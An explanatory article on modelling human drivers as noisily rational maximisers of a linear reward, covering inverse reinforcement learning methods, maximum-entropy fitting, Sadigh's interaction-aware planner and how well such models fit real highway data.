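# Modelling human drivers as rational maximisers of a linear reward, and how well the model fits real drivers

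## What the model assumes about a driver

A driver model is a set of equations that predicts what a driver will do next. Designers of self-driving cars need one because a car that merges or crosses a junction has to anticipate the people around it. One common family of models is based on an idea from economics, that the driver picks the actions with the highest score. The score is a weighted sum of a few things the driver cares about, such as speed, position in the lane and distance to other cars.

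A driver on a motorway has come up behind a slow truck. The lane to the left is open, but a faster car is approaching in it from behind. The driver can slow down and follow the truck, or pull out and pass.

In the model, a *state* consists of the positions, headings and speeds of the vehicles, together with the layout of the road. An *action* is what the driver does with the steering wheel and pedals at one moment. The modeller chooses *features*, which are quantities the driver is assumed to care about, and gives each a *weight* for how much it counts. The *reward* is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight, and it measures how good a state and action are for the driver. Some modellers use a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed. The modelled driver chooses the sequence of actions with the highest total reward over the *planning horizon*, the stretch of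 time ahead that counts in the decision.

In an invented example, only two features matter, lost speed and closeness to other cars. Following the truck means 6 units of lost speed and 1 of closeness, while pulling out means 1 unit of lost speed and 4 of closeness. If both weights are −1, following scores −7 and pulling out scores −5, so the driver passes. A more cautious driver, with a weight of −2 on closeness, faces the same options but stays behind the truck, because following scores −8 and pulling out scores −9.

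Models fitted to real traffic work the same way but use more features. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a driver in a similar position. Staying in lane at the same speed would have brought the driver too close to the car in front, and moving left would have slowed the car behind considerably, which this driver's weights penalised heavily. The model gave overtaking on the right, the remaining option, a probability of nearly 75%. For another driver, for whom a smooth ride had the most weight, the model gave staying in lane a probability of 88%, even though the left lane was faster.

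These weights cannot be observed directly, and asking drivers for them does not help much. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list some of what people trade off on a highway (following distance, distance from the curb and pedestrians, a reasonable speed, not changing lanes too often), but admit that they could not confidently specify the weights even though they were competent drivers. They therefore estimated the reward from recorded driving. Researchers call this method *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) and each recorded stretch of driving a *demonstration*.

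### Six claims in one model

The description above combines six claims, and an observation can refute one of them without refuting the others.

1. The driver maximises something.
2. The driver does so without noise, and always takes the best available action.
3. The reward is a weighted sum of features.
4. The modeller has picked the right features.
5. The driver looks a short, fixed time ahead and foresees what the others on the road will do in that time.
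6. The weights are stable and, in the simplest version, the same for every driver.

The claim that drivers maximise some reward is hard to refute, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every action equally good, and so makes any driving optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) treats the large set of rewards that fit the same behaviour as a key difficulty of the field. The claim becomes testable only when a single reward has to cover many choices. If a driver in fixed circumstances would rather pass than follow, rather follow than take the next exit, and rather take the exit than pass, the driver has no consistent ranking and no reward can reproduce the choices. Satisficing, which means keeping things within acceptable limits instead of seeking the best value, would also count against the claim. A driver who lets the gap to the truck ahead drift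 between two and three seconds, and corrects it only at the edges, does not seem to be looking for the best gap. A defender can save the claim by replying that the reward is flat inside that band, but this changes the reward's features.

The claim about noise is much easier to test. If the same driver meets the same truck in the same traffic on two mornings, and passes it on one but follows it on the other, a deterministic rational model can't explain the difference unless the two options had equal reward. For this reason, many researchers prefer a *noisily rational* model, in which the driver takes better actions more often but not always. In the usual version, the probability of an action sequence is proportional to the exponential of its reward. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces this version to the psychology of choice. It allows the driver to choose differently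 on the two mornings, but it can't account for a steady bias that makes a driver take the worse option more often than the better one, as might happen if people misjudged the truck's speed in the same direction every time.

Some work uses both versions. In her doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) estimates the weights by assuming that the driver is noisily rational, then predicts the driver's next move as the single best response. Readers have to check which version each stage uses, since a result about one may not hold for the other.

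A linear reward multiplies each feature by one number, its weight, and adds the results. The features themselves can be curved functions of speed or distance. One feature in Sadigh's model is the square of the difference between the car's speed and the speed limit. It equals 25 at 5 metres per second below the limit and 100 at 10 below, so doubling the shortfall quadruples the penalty. Another feature measures closeness to another car with a bell-shaped curve that is steep near the car and almost flat far away.

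A weighted sum does not allow one feature to change the importance of another. A unit of the speed feature is worth the same amount of the closeness feature on an empty road and in heavy traffic, in sunshine and in rain. A trade-off that shifts with circumstances would be evidence against linearity, and so would an absolute limit, such as a driver refusing to go closer than a certain gap however much time it would save. Even then, the modeller could keep the reward linear by adding a feature for "closeness in the rain". Any test of linearity therefore depends on the list of features, and a failure with one list is not enough to conclude that drivers do not have linear rewards.

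The list of features differs from paper to paper. Sadigh uses the edges of the road, the middle of the lane, speed, heading and collision avoidance. Abbeel and Ng's examples include a slight preference for the middle lane. The 2020 model of recorded traffic adds a term for the trouble a driver causes others. Leaving out a feature produces errors in a consistent direction, which disappear when the feature is added. In Germany, for example, drivers must keep to the right-hand lane when it is free. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, rebuilt the model of Sadigh and her co-workers for German highway data and found that its reward had no term for this rule. In our example, nothing in the model would bring the car back to the right after it passed the truck. Siebinga and his co-authors therefore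 tested the model only on moves to the left. Such a gap shows that the modeller's list is incomplete, but it isn't evidence about whether drivers maximise a reward.

The model assumes that a driver plans over a short horizon and knows what other vehicles will do within it. Siebinga and colleagues gave their modelled driver a horizon of five steps of 1/25 of a second, or one fifth of a second in all. Vehicles in their data averaged 29.7 metres per second, so the modelled driver was looking about six metres down the road. They also gave the driver perfect knowledge of where every adjacent vehicle would go, which they describe as a best case for the model. Sadigh similarly assumes that the human knows the self-driving car's plan over the horizon, on the grounds that the horizon is short enough for a person to extrapolate. That is a fair reason to assume foresight, but a horizon short enough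 to make foresight believable is too short for much of what drivers seem to plan. Someone who pulls out early because a truck is crawling uphill 300 metres ahead, or who puts up with a slow lane because the exit is near, is acting for a payoff well over a fifth of a second away. A collision feature that reaches far in front of the car can make up for part of this, since the penalty then starts to grow long before contact, but it can't account for the exit. Surprise is also evidence against the foresight assumption, since a driver who brakes late when another car cuts in had not foreseen it.

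The weights can vary between drivers and within a single driver. If one driver's weights predict another driver badly, only the assumption of shared weights fails, and the modeller can still fit each person separately. Sadigh began with one set of weights for everybody, learned from a single person's driving in a simulator. She then relaxed this assumption because some drivers are more aggressive and would not brake when a car merged in front of them. Her later method keeps several candidate sets of weights, such as one for attentive drivers and one for distracted drivers, and estimates during the encounter which fits best. Variation within one person is more serious. Sadigh notes that a driver's style may change when they take out their phone. If the best-fitting weights changed with every manoeuvre, weights fitted to one manoeuvre would not help predict the next.

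When Siebinga and colleagues placed their fitted drivers back in the situations they had learned from, only 40.2% made the lane change that the human had made. That is a poor result for the model's assumptions taken together, but the failure rate alone does not show whether the horizon, the features, the lack of noise or something else caused it.

### Where the model came from

The model's economic ancestor is the *random utility model*, and transport was among its first uses. Around 1970, planners forecast travel with gravity models, which treat the flow of people between two zones of a city like the pull between two masses, so larger zones exchange more trips and there are fewer trips when the journey is longer. The economist Daniel McFadden thought this too coarse and, by his account in Access Magazine, instead modelled individual travellers, each choosing between options such as car and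 bus according to self-interest. Because the modeller cannot observe all of their differing tastes, the model gives a probability for each option. In the standard form, an option's utility is a weighted sum of attributes such as cost and travel time, plus a random part for unmeasured factors. McFadden drew on earlier work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce, and Bobu and colleagues also trace the noisily rational driver to Luce's theory of choice.

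McFadden tested his models on BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco. The official forecast was that it would carry about 15% of work trips. His team used a survey and models to predict 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. He acknowledges that the forecast was partly right for the wrong reasons, since the team had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. He also argues that maximising models can work even if nobody maximises. People learn rules that keep them from straying far from their own interest, he says, so a forecast that treats them as maximisers will often be roughly right. This defence is sensible, but it only supports approximate forecasts of what many people do when making familiar choices, and merging requires predicting what one person will do in the next few seconds.

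Computer scientists reached a similar model through reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for the behaviour that earns it the most reward. In 2000, Ng and Russell studied the inverse problem of finding a reward that would explain observed behaviour, and one of their methods represented that reward as a linear function. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng used highway driving as their leading example. They assumed only that the expert they observed was "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to optimise a linear reward.

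From 2016, Sadigh and her co-workers at Berkeley put such a driver inside the planner of a simulated self-driving car. The planner was one of the first *interaction-aware controllers*, which predict how human drivers will respond to the car's own actions. The team modelled the driver with an older formula, which McFadden had used for travellers choosing from a handful of separate options. A driver, however, can steer and brake in endlessly many slightly different ways, and Bobu and colleagues think this difference is serious enough to require a new formula.

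### Why engineers adopted it

Sadigh's thesis lists three cruder alternatives: planners that treated other drivers as disturbances of limited size, assumed they would hold their current speed, or matched them to one of a few known paths. All three predict what the human will do without considering how the self-driving car affects them. The car can therefore only try to keep out of the way, and Sadigh describes the cars of the time as "overly defensive", waiting at junctions and lane changes for everyone else to go first.

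If a self-driving car is stuck behind the truck while a person drives up in the left lane, a planner that expects the person to hold a constant speed predicts that the gap will close, so the car waits. A planner with a reward model can calculate the person's best response to each thing the car might do. If the car pulls out, the modelled person slows down, because the penalty for getting too close outweighs the loss of speed. The car's own move therefore creates the gap it needs. Sadigh (2020) makes the general point in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* that a car can influence other people on the road, and that a planner which treats them as moving obstacles cannot make use of this.

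A reward also carries over to new situations better than a recording does. Abbeel and Ng observe that copying an expert's path down a highway would be useless because the traffic is different every time, whereas the expert's trade-offs still apply. Sadigh's model of a driver also has only five weights, one per feature, which can be estimated from a modest amount of driving. An engineer can see from the weights that one driver minds closeness more than another, or edit them by hand, as Sadigh did to get the attentive and distracted drivers from one generic set.

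The model assumes that the human driver responds to the car's plan without trying to influence the car. A fuller treatment would have each try to influence the other and would solve the resulting game. Sadigh rejects this partly because solving the game would take far too long, and partly because people do not solve games in everyday tasks. The simpler assumption brings the calculation close to real time, but she concedes that it would not work in adversarial encounters.

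The model lets a car plan around how other drivers will respond to it, which makes the model attractive but also makes its errors dangerous. A car that expects the driver in the left lane to slow down will pull out, and if that driver is looking at a phone, the gap will not open. Siebinga and colleagues argue for checking the driver model against real traffic before building it into a car. But they accept that a model that differs greatly from human behaviour may still be good enough if the controller stays safe when the predictions are wrong. The amount of error that is tolerable must be determined for each controller, and cannot be determined from the driver model's accuracy alone.

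## How the model is built, fitted and used to predict a driver

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) introduced the driver model that Siebinga and colleagues later rebuilt. Sadigh's thesis describes the full method, which has two stages. The first, fitting, derives a set of weights from a recording of someone driving. The second, prediction, uses those weights and a plan for the self-driving car to forecast what the person will do.

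### Five features and a simple car

In Sadigh's simulator, a car is a point with a position, a heading and a speed, and its driver has two controls, steering and acceleration. The heading changes at a rate equal to the speed times the steering input, so a parked car can't turn. The speed changes at a rate equal to the acceleration input minus a friction term that grows with speed. These equations determine the next state once every car's controls are known, so the only uncertainty is which controls the driver will choose.

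The reward at one moment is

r = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄ + w₅φ₅

where φ₁ to φ₅ are the features and w₁ to w₅ are their weights. Adding r over all the steps of the planning horizon gives the total reward, R.

| Feature | Form |
|---|---|
| φ₁, road edge | c₁ · exp(−c₂d²), where d is the distance to the edge of the road |
| φ₂, lane centre | the same kind of curve, around the middle of the lane |
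| φ₃, speed | (v − v_max)², the squared gap between the car's speed and the speed limit |
| φ₄, heading | the product of the car's heading and a vector along the road |
| φ₅, other car | a two-dimensional Gaussian (a bell-shaped hill) around the other car, longest in the direction that car is heading |

The sign of each weight comes from fitting the model to the recording. One would expect a negative weight on the squared speed gap, since drivers presumably dislike being held up, but the formula does not require it.

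The modeller sets the constants inside the features, such as c₂ or the width of the Gaussian, before fitting. When Siebinga and colleagues rebuilt the model, they tried 36 combinations of constants on their first 15 demonstrations and counted how often the resulting driver followed or changed lanes without crashing or leaving the road. The two combinations that tied for best both had a sideways spread of 1.4 metres for the Gaussian around another car, with a lengthways spread of 15 metres in one and 20 in the other. With that sideways spread, a car level with the driver in the middle of the next lane, 4 metres away, contributes less than 2% of the maximum closeness. A car 30 metres ahead in the same lane contributes about 14% if the lengthways spread is 15 metres. Because of the Gaussian's shape, the modelled driver reacts to traffic far ahead but hardly at all to a car alongside, whatever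 the fitted weights are.

Sadigh's weights came from a single driver, recorded among automated cars that followed routes computed in advance and never reacted to the person. The recording could therefore show how this driver responds to other cars, but not how the driver behaves when the other car might give way.

The file *world.py*, from a related repository of driving-simulation code, gives an example of such weights: 1 on the lane centres, −50 on the road edges, 10 on a wider curve over the road, 10 on speed and −60 on closeness to other cars. (The speed weight is positive, so the code presumably puts the minus sign inside the feature.) A disabled line underneath has 0.959, −46.271, 9.015, 8.531 and −57.604, which look like the output of a fit that someone later rounded. The rounded weights make speed count about an eighth more relative to closeness. The weights depend on the units of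 the features, so they don't rank what the driver cares about. Measuring speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second multiplies the squared speed gap by about 13, and the fit would shrink the weight by the same factor.

Consider the driver behind the truck again, this time with the curved features. Staying behind leaves the driver 5 metres per second below the limit, a squared gap of 25, with a closeness of 0.1. Changing lane brings the driver within 2 metres per second of the limit, a squared gap of 4, but raises closeness to 0.6 because of the car coming up in the other lane. Suppose that the other three features come out equal, and that the weights are −0.04 on the squared gap and −1 on closeness. The rewards are then

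staying: (−0.04 × 25) + (−1 × 0.1) = −1.10

changing lane: (−0.04 × 4) + (−1 × 0.6) = −0.76

Changing lane is better by 0.34.

### From a recording to a set of weights

Suppose that this driver meets the same situation on ten mornings, changes lane on six of them and stays behind the truck on four. A deterministic driver can't produce such a mixed record unless the two options are exactly equal, so Sadigh fits a noisily rational one. In her version, the maximum-entropy model, the probability of a sequence of controls u is

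P(u) = exp(R(u)) / ∫ exp(R(ũ)) dũ

The integral in the denominator runs over every sequence ũ that the driver could have chosen, and makes the probabilities add up to one. With only two options, it becomes a sum of two terms. The exponentials of −1.10 and −0.76 are 0.333 and 0.468, so the probability of changing lane is 0.468 / (0.333 + 0.468), or 0.58. This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Levine and Koltun (2012) point out in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* that a driver modelled this way behaves more predictably when the options differ greatly in reward, and more randomly when they are worth about the same.

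The name comes from information theory. Many probability distributions would reproduce the average features in the demonstrations, and this one is the most spread out, so it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the data. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. If there are several recordings, their probabilities are multiplied.

The denominator is hard to compute because it is a sum over all possible control sequences. Five time steps with two controls each make ten numbers. Even if each number can take only ten values, there are ten billion possible sequences, and the sum has to be recomputed each time the search tries new weights. Levine and Koltun note that the exact calculation requires the complete best policy under the current reward, and that the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. On a simulated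 robot arm, an earlier maximum-entropy method became unworkable once the arm had more than two links.

Their way round this is to look only at the neighbourhood of what the driver actually did. Close to the recorded controls u, they replace the total reward by a quadratic curve:

R(ũ) ≈ R(u) + (ũ − u)ᵀg + ½(ũ − u)ᵀH(ũ − u)

Here g is the gradient, a list of slopes showing how fast the total reward would rise if the driver changed each control a little. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which shows how the slopes themselves change. The exponential of a quadratic that curves downward is a bell curve, and the area under a bell curve has a simple formula. R(u) cancels because it appears above and below the line, and what remains is

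log P(u) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π

where d is the number of control values in the recording and |−H| is the determinant of −H.

With a single control, H is negative at a peak, so the slope term is −g²/(2|H|). Its size is exactly the reward the driver lost by not being at the top of the quadratic curve. The curvature term, ½ log|H|, grows as the peak gets sharper. The best weights are therefore ones under which the driver was near a peak and would have lost a lot of reward by moving away from it.

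As the weights grow, one term falls and the other rises, and this determines how large the fitted weights are. Suppose the slope is 1 and the curvature is −4, so the driver lost 1/8 of a unit of reward. Multiplying every weight by k multiplies this loss by k but adds ½ log k to the curvature term, and the sum of the two terms is highest at k = 4. If the driver had come twice as close to the peak, the best k would be 16. The overall size of the fitted weights therefore depends on how precisely the person drove, while the ratios between them show what the person cared about. If the demonstration were flawless, larger weights would always fit better, so there would be no best size.

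The approximation uses only the neighbourhood of the recorded path, so the path must earn more reward than small variations on it, but need not be the best path overall. Levine and Koltun see this as an advantage, and give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but has chosen a poor route. On a simple navigation task, their method recovered the right behaviour from examples that were only locally optimal, while two earlier methods did not, however many examples they had. They acknowledge that their method also learns less from each example when the examples are the best possible.

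This is a serious loss for the driver behind the truck. A driver who follows smoothly is at a local peak of the reward, because braking slightly more or turning the wheel slightly would lower it. The fit can use this to estimate how the driver trades speed against distance while following. But the approximate likelihood never compares following with changing lane, the comparison that gave the probability of 0.58, because a lane change is far outside the neighbourhood. The fitted weights can therefore explain the driver's pedal use well and still rank the two manoeuvres in the wrong order. Siebinga and colleagues recognise that a fitted driver may behave differently from the human even in the situation it was fitted to, so they thought it fair to test their drivers there.

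The method also requires features that have derivatives, so Levine and Koltun consider it poorly suited to features with sudden jumps, such as a fixed penalty for crossing a solid line. The time needed to solve directly for H⁻¹g grows with the cube of the recording's length. Levine and Koltun reduce this to linear growth by treating the car's motion as linear around the recorded path. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) argues that the gradients and inverse Hessians still take too long to compute for long trajectories, and estimates the denominator from sampled trajectories instead. Siebinga and colleagues cut each recording into sections only as long as their modelled driver's planning horizon and added up the log-likelihoods, so no section contains a whole lane change.

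Levine and Koltun also tested their method on human driving. They gave it sixteen 13-second examples from a simulator, in aggressive, evasive and tailgating styles, and compared the driving it learned with demonstrations they had held back. The average speeds matched closely for the aggressive style (158.1 kilometres per hour against the human's 158.2) and the evasive one (150.1 against 149.5), but the learned tailgater was slower than the real one (97.5 against 115.3). These results are encouraging for the likelihood formula but provide little evidence about linear rewards, because this test used a nonlinear version in which a flexible curve-fitting method turns the features into a reward. Average speed is also easy to match, and a model could match it yet mistime every lane change.

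### When the demonstration lies in a valley

The formula works only if the reward curves downward around the recorded driving. If it curves upward, a large enough change of controls in either direction would have increased the reward. The quadratic curve then rises without limit on both sides, so the area under its exponential is infinite. The determinant of −H is also negative, so its logarithm does not exist.

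Levine and Koltun expect good weights to avoid valleys, but it is hard to find starting weights that put every demonstration on a peak. They therefore add a dummy feature, a regulariser, with zero slope and a curvature of −1 in every control. It only bends the reward downward and carries no information about what the driver wants. They double its weight until every demonstration is on a peak. If the curvature for some control is +3, a dummy weight of 1 leaves +2, a weight of 2 leaves +1, and a weight of 4 gives −1, which is enough to start the search.

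The driver's real reward does not contain this dummy feature, so its weight has to be zero by the end of the fitting. Removing the feature too quickly makes the Hessian almost impossible to invert, and the calculation becomes unstable. Levine and Koltun therefore use the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique, to remove it gradually. They solve a series of fitting problems with a penalty on the feature's weight, and make the penalty ten times stronger whenever a round fails to reduce that weight.

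Ordinary motorway driving can put a car in a valley of the reward. The lane-centre feature peaks in the middle of each lane, and if the peaks are narrow, it dips between them, so a car crossing the line is at that feature's lowest point between the lanes. The Gaussian around another car causes a similar problem at close range, where a negative weight makes the reward curve upward. Other features may make the total reward curve downward again, but if they don't, the problem arises in lane changes and tight gaps, which a driver model most needs to explain.

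Siebinga and colleagues could not fit the model to 2,302 of the 5,581 lane changes (41%) in the German highway data. Most of the failures seem to come from the speed feature. A positive weight on the squared speed gap makes the reward curve upward, and would mean that the driver enjoys being far from the desired speed. In 97% of the failed cases, the search began by pushing the speed weight towards positive values at least ten times as strongly as it pushed any other weight. They found no such push in a random sample of 100 successful cases.

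The fit may have failed because of the target speed Siebinga and colleagues chose. They did not know how fast each driver wanted to go, so they used the highest speed in that vehicle's recording. A driver is therefore below the target at almost every moment, and one who is content at 28 metres per second but once reached 31 seems to be driving slower than he wants. Siebinga and colleagues suggest that features based on a maximum speed may not suit real traffic, but also that the fit might have worked if they had forced the speed weight to stay negative. The model might therefore still be usable with that constraint, but a successful fit would not show that the speed feature is right. The regulariser would not settle the question either. It can help the search past a bad starting point, but it must be gone by the end, so it can't help when a positive speed weight fits the demonstration better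 throughout.

### Predicting the driver's response

Once the weights are fitted, the self-driving car has to predict what the driver will do. Sadigh begins with a two-player game in which the car and the driver each have a reward and neither knows the other's. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. Besides the objections about computing time and human habits, she mentions two technical ones. No known method solves such games when the controls are continuous, as steering and braking are, and a game can have several equilibria with no way to tell which will occur. For example, if the car and the driver are heading for the same gap, the car goes and the driver waits in one equilibrium, and the driver goes and the car waits in another.

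She replaces the game in two steps. The person first guesses the rest of the car's plan from what the car has done so far, and then picks the best response to that guess. Next she sets the guess equal to the car's real plan, a. The prediction is

u*(a) = the u that maximises R(u, a)

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) say more directly in a companion paper, *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, that they model the human "as having access to" the car's plan in advance.

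In this simpler game, which Sadigh later described as a leader–follower game, the car always commits to a plan first and the person adapts. This fixed order solves the problem of several equilibria, but it lets the car choose the outcome. At the gap, the car can choose to go first, and the modelled driver will give way if waiting reduces its reward less than a near miss would. The modelled driver never speeds up to make the car back off, as a real driver might, because it treats the car's plan as settled. The demonstrations could not have corrected this, because the cars in them followed fixed routes, so drivers had no reason to try to influence them.

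The car then chooses the plan a that maximises its own total reward, C(u*(a), a), where u*(a) is the person's predicted response. It carries out only the first step of this plan, then plans again from where the two cars actually are. This method is called model predictive control. Replanning quickly corrects errors in position, but not errors in the weights, which Sadigh fixes beforehand in this version of the model.

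### How the car works out its own influence

Trying every possible plan would take too long, so the car starts from one plan and improves it bit by bit. For this it needs to know how C changes when it alters a slightly. There are two effects, one direct and one through the person:

dC/da = (∂C/∂u)(du*/da) + ∂C/∂a

Most of this is routine calculus. The difficult piece is du*/da, the change in the person's best response when the car's plan changes, because u* is itself the result of a search and has no formula. Sadigh gets it by implicit differentiation. At the person's best response, the slope of R with respect to u must be zero, or the person could still improve. If the car changes its plan, the response has to move so that the slope stays at zero. Differentiating that condition and solving gives

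du*/da = −[∂²R/∂u²]⁻¹ ∂²R/∂u∂a

In an invented example, a person wants to drive at 30 metres per second but also to match the speed of the self-driving car ahead. Let the person's reward be −(s − 30)² − 3(s − q)², where s is the person's speed and q is the car's. The second derivative with respect to s is −8 and the mixed derivative is 6, so the formula gives 6/8, or 0.75. When the car slows by 1 metre per second, the person slows by 0.75. Solving for the best speed directly gives s = 7.5 + 0.75q, which agrees. Now suppose the car gains 2 units of reward for each metre per second that the person slows down, and loses 1 for each metre per second that it slows down itself. If the car slows by 1 metre per second, it gains 1.5 units because the person slows down and loses 1 because it does, for a net gain of 0.5.

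Sadigh feeds these slopes to L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates the curvature of the problem as it goes.

Of the five features, only the Gaussian around the other car depends on what the self-driving car does, so the mixed derivative ∂²R/∂u∂a depends entirely on that Gaussian's weight and shape. The car can influence the modelled person only by changing how close the two will get, so an indicator light or a wave has no effect. If the Gaussian is too wide, the model will predict that people give way to a manoeuvre they would hardly notice, and if it is too narrow, the model will predict that the car has no influence until it is almost touching them.

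Implicit differentiation requires the person's response to be at a smooth peak of their reward. A driver with the accelerator on the floor may not be at one, because the slope of the reward need not be zero at a physical limit. Sadigh and colleagues include features for the limits of the controls, and *world.py* has a similar term with a weight of 100, so the limits can act as penalties inside the reward instead of hard stops. This does not help when a small change in the car's plan makes the person switch from following the truck to passing it, because the response then jumps from one peak to another and has no derivative at that point. A search that follows slopes also tends to settle on the peak nearest its starting point, so the predicted manoeuvre can depend on that starting point.

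### A noisy driver for fitting, a perfect one for predicting

Fitting the model thus assumes that the driver is noisily rational, while prediction assumes that the driver is deterministic. The poster for *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, describes the human as "noisily optimal" when explaining how to learn the weights, but as maximising the reward when explaining how to plan. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the work, calls the person's actions "(noisily) optimal" (brackets in the original).

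In the truck example, the rewards were −1.10 for staying and −0.76 for changing lane. The deterministic driver always changes lane, while the noisily rational driver does so with probability 0.58. Multiplying both weights by ten changes the rewards to −11.0 and −7.6. The deterministic driver still always changes lane, but the noisily rational driver now does so with probability 0.97. The record of six lane changes in ten mornings is more than a thousand times as likely under the original weights as under the larger ones, so the two sets are easy to distinguish when fitting the model. Deterministic prediction gives the same forecast for both, so it discards whatever fitting revealed about how consistent the driver is.

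Small errors in the weights can also reverse the deterministic forecast when two options are nearly equal. No fit to a few minutes of driving could determine the closeness weight to within 0.1. Yet changing it from −1.6 to −1.7, with the speed weight fixed at −0.04, switches the deterministic driver from always changing lane to never changing lane. The same change lowers the noisily rational driver's probability of changing lane only from 0.51 to just under 0.50.

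The mismatch often does little harm. When the person stays in one lane and only their braking is uncertain, the likely actions cluster around the best one, so the best one is a reasonable forecast. A planner that replans at every step can correct for the small errors. In the user study, drivers moved in the intended direction, though they did not match the model's ideal driver. The mismatch does harm when the likely actions form two separate groups, as they do behind the truck. A car that plans only for the lane change has no plan for the other 42% of cases, and replanning may come too late if the car has already moved into the space that was predicted to open up. Sadigh names planning with a probabilistic model of the driver, instead of with the most probable actions, as one of the important next steps.

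Sadigh and colleagues use both models of the driver in a single loop. Their car assigns a probability to each candidate set of weights. After the person acts, it multiplies each probability by the chance that a noisily rational driver with those weights would have acted that way. To choose its next move, the car predicts a perfect response for each candidate and averages over the candidates. Suppose the car starts with equal probabilities for the driver in the truck example and a more cautious one, who has a closeness weight of −2 and would change lane with probability 0.46. If the person changes lane, the probability of the bolder driver rises from 50% to 56%. With all the weights ten times larger, it would rise to 85%. The overall size of the weights does not affect the response the car predicts for either driver, but it determines how quickly the probabilities shift towards one of them.

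## What theory says about inferring a driver's reward

Fitted reward weights can be wrong and still produce good driving. Abbeel and Ng proved that, under their assumptions, a program that learns to drive by imitating a person can do about as well as that person, judged by the person's own reward, without identifying that reward.

### Imitation without the true weights

Abbeel and Ng discount the future, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much. They describe a driver by a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For any policy π, they add up the features along the drive in the same discounted way:

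μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Here φ(s₀), φ(s₁) and so on are the lists of feature values at successive steps, and E is an average over the traffic the driver might meet. The reward at each step is w · φ, and the weights w are the same at every step, so the expected total reward is w · μ(π). The policy therefore affects the expected total reward only through μ(π), a list of totals, one per feature.

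Suppose that a person's totals are μ_E and an imitator's are μ̃. Their rewards differ by

|w · μ̃ − w · μ_E| = |w · (μ̃ − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ̃ − μ_E‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Abbeel and Ng scale the weights so that their absolute values add up to at most 1, which keeps ‖w‖ at or below 1. If the two lists are within ε of each other, the two rewards are therefore within ε as well, whatever the weights are.

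For example, suppose the person accumulates 3.00 units of lost speed and 1.00 of closeness, and the imitator accumulates 3.03 and 1.04. The two lists of totals are √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 apart. Whether the person cares only about speed, only about closeness or about some mixture, the imitator's total reward is within 0.05 of the person's.

To find such an imitator, the algorithm looks in each round for the weights under which the person beats every imitator so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and starts again, until no weights give the person a margin above ε. With k features, the number of rounds grows roughly as k log k. Abbeel and Ng also prove that a certain number of recordings is enough:

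m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

where δ is the chance of failure. With five features, γ = 0.9, a 5% chance of failure and a tolerance of one tenth of the largest possible total reward, this comes to about 5,300 recordings. The bound is very cautious. In their driving demonstration, they used a single two-minute recording for each style.

The simulated car in that demonstration travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. One author drove it in five styles, including a "nice" one that avoided collisions and preferred the right-hand lane, and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. Fifteen features described the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. For the nice style, the right-hand lane total was 0.598 for the driver and 0.604 for the imitator. The match was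 less close for the nasty style, where the middle-lane totals were 0.467 and 0.320. Abbeel and Ng chose each imitator by inspection after 30 rounds and had no true reward to score it against, so the demonstration illustrates the method more than it tests it.

The guarantee also covers only averages, which makes it weaker for prediction than for imitation. The imitator may be a mixture that picks one of several policies at random at the start of each drive. Suppose a person always follows trucks at a moderate distance, with a closeness of 0.5. An imitator that tailgates on half its drives, with a closeness of 1, and stays far back on the others, with a closeness of 0, earns the same average closeness reward under any weight, but it never follows a truck at the person's distance.

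The guarantee also requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of the chosen features (to lie in their span). If the true reward is only close to such a sum, Abbeel and Ng show that the imitator's loss is at most proportional to the largest gap between the two in any state. This bound is reassuring when the gap is small, but a missing feature can make it large. Sadigh's features treat the middle of every lane alike, so an imitator could match all five totals of a German driver who keeps right except to overtake, and still never leave the left-hand lane.

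### Many rewards for the same driving

Abbeel and Ng do not guarantee that the inferred weights match the driver's own. In one of the driving styles they tested, the person stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The policy chosen to imitate this style was based on weights of 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane, −0.51 for the right lane, and between −0.01 and −0.02 for driving off the road on either side. Taken literally, these weights mean the driver would rather leave the road than use the right-hand lane. The person had shown no such preference, since someone who never leaves the middle lane gives no evidence about how they would rank the alternatives.

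Different rewards can explain the same driving, and a constant reward, which fits any driving, is only the extreme case. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly which rewards an observer cannot tell apart. It finds that two kinds of change to the reward do not affect a noisily rational driver's behaviour, so even unlimited data cannot reveal them.

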